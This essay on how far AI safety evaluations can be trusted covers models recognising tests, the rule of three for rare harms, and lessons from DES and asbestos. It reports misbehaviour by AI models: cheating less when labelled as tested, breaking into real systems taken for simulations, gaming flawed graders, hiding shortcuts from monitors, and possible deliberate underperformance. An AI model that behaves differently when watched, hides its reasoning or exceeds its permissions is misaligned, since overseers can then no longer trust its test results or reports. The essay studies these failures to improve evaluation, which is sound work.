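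Anthropic has therefore begun to examine its models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity examines transcripts from automated audits, and another AI model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

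The 43% figure should be lower than the share of tests that Mythos 5.2 recognised, because Anthropic's definition leaves out cases in which the model recognised a test and carried on as usual. The figure also depends on a judge's interpretation of internal readings, and it covers only staged audits.

A model also doesn't have a single level of test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between different measures of recognition was statistically significant. A model that seldom mentions tests may still be good at detecting them, so developers who give one number in a system card need to explain what they counted.

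### Whether the belief changes behaviour

Some experiments have found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and summarises several studies. Aranguri and Bloom found that models that mentioned being tested tended to behave more safely. For one model, Kimi K2.5, they showed that recognising the test increased refusals on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues altered models' reasoning about being tested and found that such reasoning made secret rule-breaking less common. Some of the apparent benefit of training against that behaviour may therefore have come from models noticing the test.

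In another study from the same survey, researchers trained models on documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. This result is more of a problem for anyone who relies on the models' written reasoning.

Other evidence shows only a correlation between recognizing a test and being cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refused more often when they thought they were being tested, whether on their abilities or their safety. But a prompt that looks dangerous could cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

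A small outside experiment in November 2026 directly changed whether models believed they were being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
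|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The label made little difference to how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but it cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths. An evaluator who ran only the labelled version would conclude that Fable 5.2 cheated less than a seventh as often as Fable 5.1. Without the label, it cheated about 60% as often. Test recognition can exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next, which matters because developers often justify a release by comparing the new model with the old one.

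The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice chose the wording that seemed most likely to have an effect. Even the 34% may underestimate the rate in real use, since the model could have suspected a test without being told. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice tentatively judged that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

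Anthropic's figures don't show how much recognising a test changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or whether it made the model's choices better or worse. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of either.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

A model can also mistake real systems for a test, and this has already done damage. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's prompts had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in an outside company's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching 141,006 test runs. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

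In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. Its researchers had shown each piece of information that Mythos 5 received during the incident, without context, to other copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its steps.

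The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. When they gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, much as before. It stopped using the original route only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

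A mistaken belief does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic described the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever let it continue, and its behaviour as reckless. When researchers asked whether its actions might do real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on whether it thought its operators were watching.

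In one of the other incidents, an internal research model tested its surroundings and wrongly concluded that it was using a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most replays of that moment it continued. In another, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise included it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a separate case, reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

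Anthropic suggests that because many training tasks take place in simulations, a model may learn to assume that an uncertain situation is also a simulation. It may also learn that harmful actions are acceptable in simulations. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will be on its best behaviour when it suspects a test.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such an exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

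In every harmful run, the two newer models had first written, correctly, that the environment was simulated. That makes the 31% and 33% figures hard to interpret. The models might do the same to a real system that they mistook for a simulation, or they might have noticed flaws in the test that a real system would not have. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created.

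### A training penalty that hid the evidence

Written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing. When Anthropic gave the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its monitoring systems, the system flagged about 1% of the model's actions. After researchers removed the written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had led the monitor to treat it that way too.

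Training can also make this evidence less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

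If those features roughly track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Counting only the shortcuts it mentioned would have shown a drop of about a tenth, when the total had risen by about a quarter.

This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same pressure could presumably teach a model to stop mentioning tests, and an evaluator would then think the model was recognising tests less often when it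 was only mentioning them less often.

### What a clean result is worth

The value of a good test result depends on how many of the test runs the model recognised and how much difference that made. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 43% of the runs, its rate of misbehaviour in the others is:

2% ÷ 0.57 = 3.5%

If it recognises 95% of them, the rate in the others is:

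2% ÷ 0.05 = 40%

If a model recognises a moderate share of its test runs as tests, the result will be somewhat too favourable, and if it recognises nearly all of them, the result can be almost worthless as a guide to ordinary use. Even a perfect score has this weakness, because evaluators can learn about ordinary use only from the runs that the model took for real.

Even this calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes that the runs the model didn't recognise as tests are typical. Evaluators have to stage the most dangerous situations, and staged situations may be the easiest to recognise. The unrecognised runs could therefore mostly involve milder situations.

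Tests of dangerous abilities are affected differently, because a model that recognises one might deliberately do badly. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. A high score is still good evidence of danger, since a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks, but a low score needs further checking.

The most useful evidence to support a clean result would come from running the same test while varying only whether the model believes it is being tested. If its behaviour stays the same, how often it recognises tests matters much less. Anthropic's constitution already asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested, so a system card could report how well they do. For Fable 5.2, the gap between 34% and 7% would have been more informative than either number.

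Evaluators can also try to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and repeat the test. They would then need to confirm that they had suppressed the kind of recognition that affects safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* warns that the overall rate of recognition can change while the rate of that kind changes differently or not at all.

A positive control, meaning a model expected to show the fault, also helps evaluators check that a test can detect it. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another real incident, in which OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed grading did so in 38% of runs. The test could still miss a model that had the fault but hid it whenever it recognised a test.

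To catch such a model, evaluators need evidence from situations that give no sign of being a test. For chatbots, replays of real conversations come close to this, and monitoring after release comes closer. Emissions measurements on the open road similarly exposed Volkswagen's cars after they had passed in the laboratory.

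## How many trials it takes to find a rare harm

A test can look for the right harm under realistic conditions and still find nothing if the harm is rare and the test is small. An evaluator can use a short calculation to work out what rates of harm a clean result rules out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product causes harm in a fraction p of uses. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, an evaluator can ask how large p could be before such a run of luck became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

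(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

According to the rule of three, if a harm does not occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. That bound is about 1% after 300 trials without harm and about 0.1% after 3,000. Similarly, a study needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 1,000.

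Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only a death rate above about 3%. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions that people who use such bounds in later calculations to be conservative may get misleading answers.

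The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of people and conditions as real use, and that the examiners notice every case of harm. If they notice only half the cases, the bound doubles. Bishop (2015), a safety engineer, gave a worst-case formula for doubts about the assumptions, in which the product always fails if they are wrong. With 10,000 clean trials and a 1% chance that the assumptions are wrong, the bound becomes:

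(1% × 1) + (99% × 0.03%) = 1.03%

That is about 34 times the original bound of 0.03%. Running more trials would barely reduce the higher figure, so the evaluator would do better to check the assumptions.

### Why a DES trial would probably have missed the cancer

Ibarreta and Swan, in *The DES story*, cite an estimate that fewer than 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the vaginal cancer that DES caused. The larger of the two placebo-controlled trials in the early 1950s gave the drug to about 840 pregnant women, who would have had about 420 daughters. Even if the risk had been a full 1 in 1,000, the figures would have been:

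Expected cases: 420 × 0.001 = 0.42

Chance of at least one case: 1 − 0.999^420 = 34%

If doctors had traced every daughter and examined her for 20 years, they would probably still have found no cancer. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, they would have needed to follow about 3,000 daughters, which would have required about 6,000 treated pregnancies.

Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston found the link by starting with the disease. Seven of eight young women with the cancer had mothers who had taken DES, compared with none of 32 similar women without the cancer. This comparison needed only 40 women, whereas a trial of 840 pregnancies would probably have missed the link. The researchers were also lucky that seven of the eight patients had come to a single hospital where doctors had prescribed a lot of DES. Ibarreta and Swan think the danger might have gone unrecognised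 if those patients had been spread over several hospitals.

The trial was large enough to reveal more common harms. DES also caused non-cancerous changes in the vagina, cervix and womb of many exposed daughters. If a change affected one daughter in ten, examining 30 of them would have given doctors a better than 95% chance of finding it, provided they knew how to look.

An even smaller study could have detected the harm from thalidomide, which could affect up to half of pregnancies exposed in the sensitive weeks. At that rate, five exposed pregnancies would have given a 97% chance of at least one affected baby (1 − 0.5^5). Even at a risk of one in ten, 30 pregnancies would have been enough. Severely shortened limbs are obvious at birth and otherwise very rare, so two or three cases in such a small group would have alarmed doctors. They could have followed pregnant women who were already taking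 the drug, without giving it to anyone for the study.

But only women who took thalidomide during those weeks count towards n. That excludes nearly all of the roughly 20,000 patients in Richardson-Merrell's American trials, only 207 of whom were known to be pregnant.

### Ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose that evaluators hold 10,000 test conversations with an AI model and none goes wrong. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people then have a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day with the model, up to 30,000 could fail every day. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one a day will fail, the evaluators would need 300 million test conversations without a failure, as many as people would have with the model in three days.

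In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often an unsafe model would pass tests of various sizes without a failure.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
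| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur examined eight widely used test sets, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, and argues that critics go too far when they call such tests worthless. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is good evidence that a model fails less than once in 100 prompts of that kind, but almost no evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000.

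Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts. Evaluators need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

Readers can do these calculations only if developers publish the numbers. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even a published total can be hard to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result based on repeated attempts at one task and an Anthropic result that counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Readers can't use either total directly as n in the rule of three.

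An imperfect detector also weakens the bound. In OpenAI's work on simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of GPT-5.4's real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. With a perfect search, the upper bound on the rate of any one kind would have been about 0.0004%. The researchers assumed only that their search would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, so their upper bound was 0.0029%, about seven times as high.

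A small test can still be strong evidence if it concentrates on the cases most likely to go wrong, as a study of thalidomide in early pregnancy would have done. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled red team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. The team is therefore nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 answers without a failure to distinguish equally well between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But the red team has to measure these success rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and it has to count its whole campaign as one trial because each prompt builds on the last.

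### Forecasting failures from near misses

A harmless answer can also be a near miss, because language models choose their words partly at random and may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt they usually refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 dangerous requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when given each one once, but answered 74% harmfully at least once when given each one 10,000 times.

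Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measured the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They could estimate it by asking many times, but in most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is much cheaper. They then converted p into a score:

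ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for the riskiest prompts:

ln S ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to rarer prompts. On this line, the score rises by the same amount each time prompts become ten times rarer.

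For example, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the forecast, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last exponent gives a probability of 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts, asked once each, would probably have shown no failures.

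The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, using several Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a comparison that used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, it was that close 86% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average prompt.

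A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a release decision, but a clean test alone would have given no forecast of the worst prompt. A harder problem is that the method assumes users will send the same mix of prompts as the testers, and attackers who adapt to the model's refusals break that assumption. The largest deployments in the experiments were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, with far fewer prompts than the billions a popular model receives.

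Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. They identified two causes that depend on the model: the highest scores may curve away from the straight line, or the test may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A deployment of 891 prompts usually included at least one attack, but a test of 44 usually included none, so a line fitted to the ordinary prompts could not have predicted what the attacks would do.

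Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fit the forecast. In an artificial task where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They warn that training may lower a model's risk score without making it safer, for instance if the model leaks the password later in its reply.

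Angell and colleagues found a better way to measure p. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collected harmful answers from it, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate a harm rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators can't use it on closed models.

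They also found that an innocent rewording could greatly change a request's risk. One request about spreading xenophobia had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but a reworded version had a 19% chance. An evaluator who tests only one wording of each request could easily miss the risk.

### When failures are not independent

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. Such prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction, in which m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group:

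Effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Even a weak correlation between prompts can make a large test much less informative. If 10,000 prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. These figures are approximate.

Dependence also matters after release. Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, whereas patients who take the same drug differ from one another. Suppose a certain phrase makes a model reveal dangerous instructions. Millions of ordinary conversations could pass without this failure because nobody has used the phrase yet. If someone then posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day, and the failure rate measured earlier no longer applies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference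 via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failures by multiplying the measured rate by the number of queries, and acknowledges that this does not model correlated failures or adaptive attackers.

Developers can't fully solve the problem by adding a second AI system to check the first. When each system misses 1 dangerous request in 100, only 1 in 10,000 will get past both if their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 100 will if they share the same blind spot.

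Separately built systems do tend to fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed together far more often than chance would predict. Researchers have since found the same pattern in programs written by AI models. In one study of 12 models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Buying the second system from another company may therefore not solve the problem. A developer who relies on two safeguards needs to measure how often both fail on the same request.

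## Allowing for harm that appears late: DES, asbestos disease and long-term use of AI

The rule of three covers only harms that appear before a trial ends, so adding more people does not help to detect later ones. Doctors could have followed 10,000 women on DES until they gave birth and seen no sign of the cancer it caused, because that cancer developed in the women's daughters many years later. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears on average about 40 years after a person first breathes asbestos.

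### How doctors came to give DES to pregnant women

Charles Dodds and his colleagues first made DES in England in 1938. It worked as a pill and cost about $2 a gram to produce, compared with $300 for natural oestrogen, according to Abboud's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) in the US*. Nobody held a patent on it, and more than 300 companies eventually made it.

Signs of danger appeared almost at once. The first report of cancer in animals treated with DES came out in 1938, and several more followed by 1941. Dodds found that the drug could prevent or end pregnancies in rats and rabbits, and he warned that synthetic oestrogens might cause cancer. The FDA still approved DES for menopausal symptoms in 1941.

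Oestrogen levels fall when a pregnancy is failing. Doctors noticed the fall in women who miscarried and mistook it for the cause, which led to the idea of using DES to prevent miscarriage. In the 1940s Olive and George Smith of Harvard gave DES to many pregnant women and published encouraging results, but their trials had no control groups, so the Smiths could not tell how many of the pregnancies would have continued anyway. The FDA approved this use of DES in 1947 on evidence of this kind.

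By then there were also signs that the drug reached the fetus. In 1945 a doctor named Karnaky, an early supporter of the treatment, described newborns with darkened skin around the nipples, an effect of oestrogen. Three years later Bernard Laplan, a physician who believed that DES worked, warned that high doses might have latent effects on the child's reproductive system. He advised against giving DES to women with a family history of cancer.

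William Dieckmann at the University of Chicago ran the larger of the two controlled trials. Every pregnant woman at the university's maternity hospital took part and was randomly assigned to receive DES or a placebo. According to the Institute of Medicine, nobody told the women that they were in a study or what they were taking. In 1953 Dieckmann reported no significant difference in miscarriages or other complications.

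In 1978 Brackbill and Berendes reanalysed the published figures from Dieckmann's 1953 trial and found that DES had increased the risk of the problems it was supposed to prevent. The methods they used had been available in 1953. According to Ibarreta and Swan, Brackbill and Berendes thought a proper analysis at the time might have prevented nearly 20 years of exposure. That may be optimistic, since doctors were already ignoring a clear finding that the drug did not work, but evidence of harm would have been harder to ignore.

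Advertisements recommended DES for all pregnancies. Robinson and Shettles, who had also found it ineffective, wrote in 1952 that magazines had praised it so often that only a courageous doctor would refuse a patient who asked for it. Ten years after Dieckmann's trial, the National Academy of Sciences still rated it "possibly effective". In 1965 Dodds noted that nobody had tested DES for long-term toxicity, and said people should be thankful that it had turned out to be so harmless. As late as 1971, about 30,000 American babies were exposed to it before birth.

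Ibarreta and Swan draw the lesson from 1953 that a drug with no benefit cannot justify any risk, and DES was already known to cause cancer in animals. The lesson holds even if nobody could have foreseen the cancer that appeared later. Showing that DES did not prevent miscarriage took a couple of years, while the cancer took two decades to appear. Testing whether a product works is therefore one of the few quick ways to protect people from harm that appears late.

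### Why doctors noticed the cancer

In 1966 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston began to see young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer they knew only in older patients. Arthur Herbst and the pathologist Robert Scully collected the cases and interviewed the patients' mothers. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) reports that one mother mentioned taking DES during her pregnancy and wondered whether it was linked to the disease.

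Herbst's team then compared eight patients, aged 15 to 22, with 32 women who did not have the cancer. Seven of the patients had mothers who took DES. Ibarreta and Swan write that none of the other 32 women did, while UChicago Medicine says that one did. With either count, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is below one in 100,000.

The discovery depended on luck. A handful of cases stood out because the cancer was almost unknown at that age. If DES had caused a few extra cases of a common disease, doctors would hardly have noticed. The cases also appeared at one hospital, because the Smiths had run their early DES experiments there a generation before. Finally, a mother had to remember a pill she had taken more than 15 years earlier.

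Without the cancer, doctors would probably have missed the more common damage too. Abboud reports that about a third of the daughters had abnormal tissue in the vagina or cervix and that a quarter were infertile. Only a special examination could reveal the tissue changes, and before 1971 doctors had no reason to perform one.

But some of these changes were present very early. In 1979 researchers described them in stillborn babies whose mothers had taken DES. The cancer took about 20 years to develop, but pathologists could have found the first signs of damage in the 1950s if they had looked. Other late effects of the drug have continued to emerge, including a higher risk of breast cancer in the daughters after age 40.

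### Asbestos and evidence that always comes too late

The best early figures on delayed harm come from a study the British government published in 1930. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that none of those employed for less than four years had the disease, compared with 66% of those employed for 20 years or more. A study that followed newly hired workers for only three years would probably have found no asbestosis, however many workers it included.

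Even the 66% was probably too low, because Merewether and Price examined only people who still worked in the industry. Those who had become too ill to work had left, as they would have left the Ohio garages in the study of leaded petrol. Gee and Greenberg call a related mistake the "pensioners' party fallacy". In the 1980s, asbestos workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues at the factory's annual party as proof that the work was safe, but former colleagues who had died or were seriously ill were not there to be seen.

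The length of exposure that causes a disease and the delay before it appears are separate quantities, as the table shows.

| Disease | Exposure usually needed | Delay after first exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Ten years or more | None found before 4 years; 66% of workers affected after 20 |
| Lung cancer from asbestos | Ten years or more | 20 to 25 years |
| Mesothelioma | Sometimes only months | About 40 years |
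| Vaginal cancer from DES | Part of one pregnancy | 15 to 22 years in the first eight patients |

A short exposure can therefore do harm that takes decades to appear, and a study that follows people only while they use a product will miss it. In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported on 392 workers, mostly insulators, who had first worked with asbestos at least 20 years earlier, and found asbestosis in 339 of them. The workers' lung cancer rate was seven times normal, but the excess became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up. A study that stopped after ten years would have found no clear excess, and a company could have cited it as evidence that asbestos was safe.

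Waiting did not settle the matter either, because factory conditions kept changing. In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who had died of lung disease. The man had said that ten people worked in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. But Murray said that factories now took more care to keep workers from inhaling dust, so the disease was less likely. The inquiry did not check the man's story and left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

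People made the same argument again after the dust rules of 1931. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that workers at a Rochdale factory who had been exposed for at least 20 years had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Most of those workers had started under the old conditions, and few people had worked under the new ones long enough to develop the disease. In 1964 other researchers studied workers in the parts of the factory covered by the rules and suggested that the special danger to life might have been completely eliminated, although it was still too early for them to know.

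Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". The people who have been exposed for long enough to fall ill were exposed under conditions that no longer exist, and it is too early to know how present conditions will affect people. A manufacturer can always say that the bad results are out of date, and nobody can disprove it for another 20 years, by which time conditions will have changed again.

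The old evidence is still useful if the harm depends on dose. Lower levels of asbestos dust might reduce the risk of cancer, but no one had found a safe level, so there was no reason to assume they removed it. Gee and Greenberg argue that people should then assume present exposures are harmful until there is good evidence that they are not.

### What could be slow in AI

Many of a chatbot's faults are visible as soon as it answers, but changes in the person using it appear more slowly. Over months, someone might come to depend on a chatbot for company or lose a skill through lack of practice, even though every conversation looks harmless. An evaluator cannot see this by reading only the model's replies and has to measure users repeatedly to find it.

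### Trials of dependence and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free).

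People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so participants who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Since every group used a chatbot, those changes could also have come from the season or the holidays.

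Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial that could provide better evidence about causes. They altered the internal activity of an open model to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

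At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in all groups, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had increased people's wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points. A single conversation had no clear effect on that wish, so a one-session test would have missed the increase.

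The study found no measurable benefit to mental or social health from a month with a relationship-seeking model, but it also did not find that relationship-seeking made people's mental health worse. As with DES in 1953, researchers could establish the lack of benefit long before they could know about any serious harm.

A smaller trial is a reason not to call every such product addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

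Two observational studies published in 2026 followed people for about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who kept up more intensive use reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. The links were weak, and the second survey measured chatbot use, contact with people and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

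Zhang and colleagues avoided part of Merewether and Price's mistake by including 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI. But 63% of the original group did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over the year (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). On a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but not the reverse. They call their analysis exploratory.

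The doctors who prescribed DES mistook a consequence of miscarriage for its cause, and heavy chatbot use may likewise be partly a consequence of loneliness. The evidence so far indicates that some chatbot designs increase attachment within weeks and that heavy long-term use tends to go with slightly lower well-being. Nobody has yet shown that chatbots do serious, lasting harm to the average user, though averages could hide harm to a vulnerable minority.

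### Studies of lost skill

Doctors looking for growths in the bowel can use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether using it made Polish doctors worse at finding growths without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), they compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

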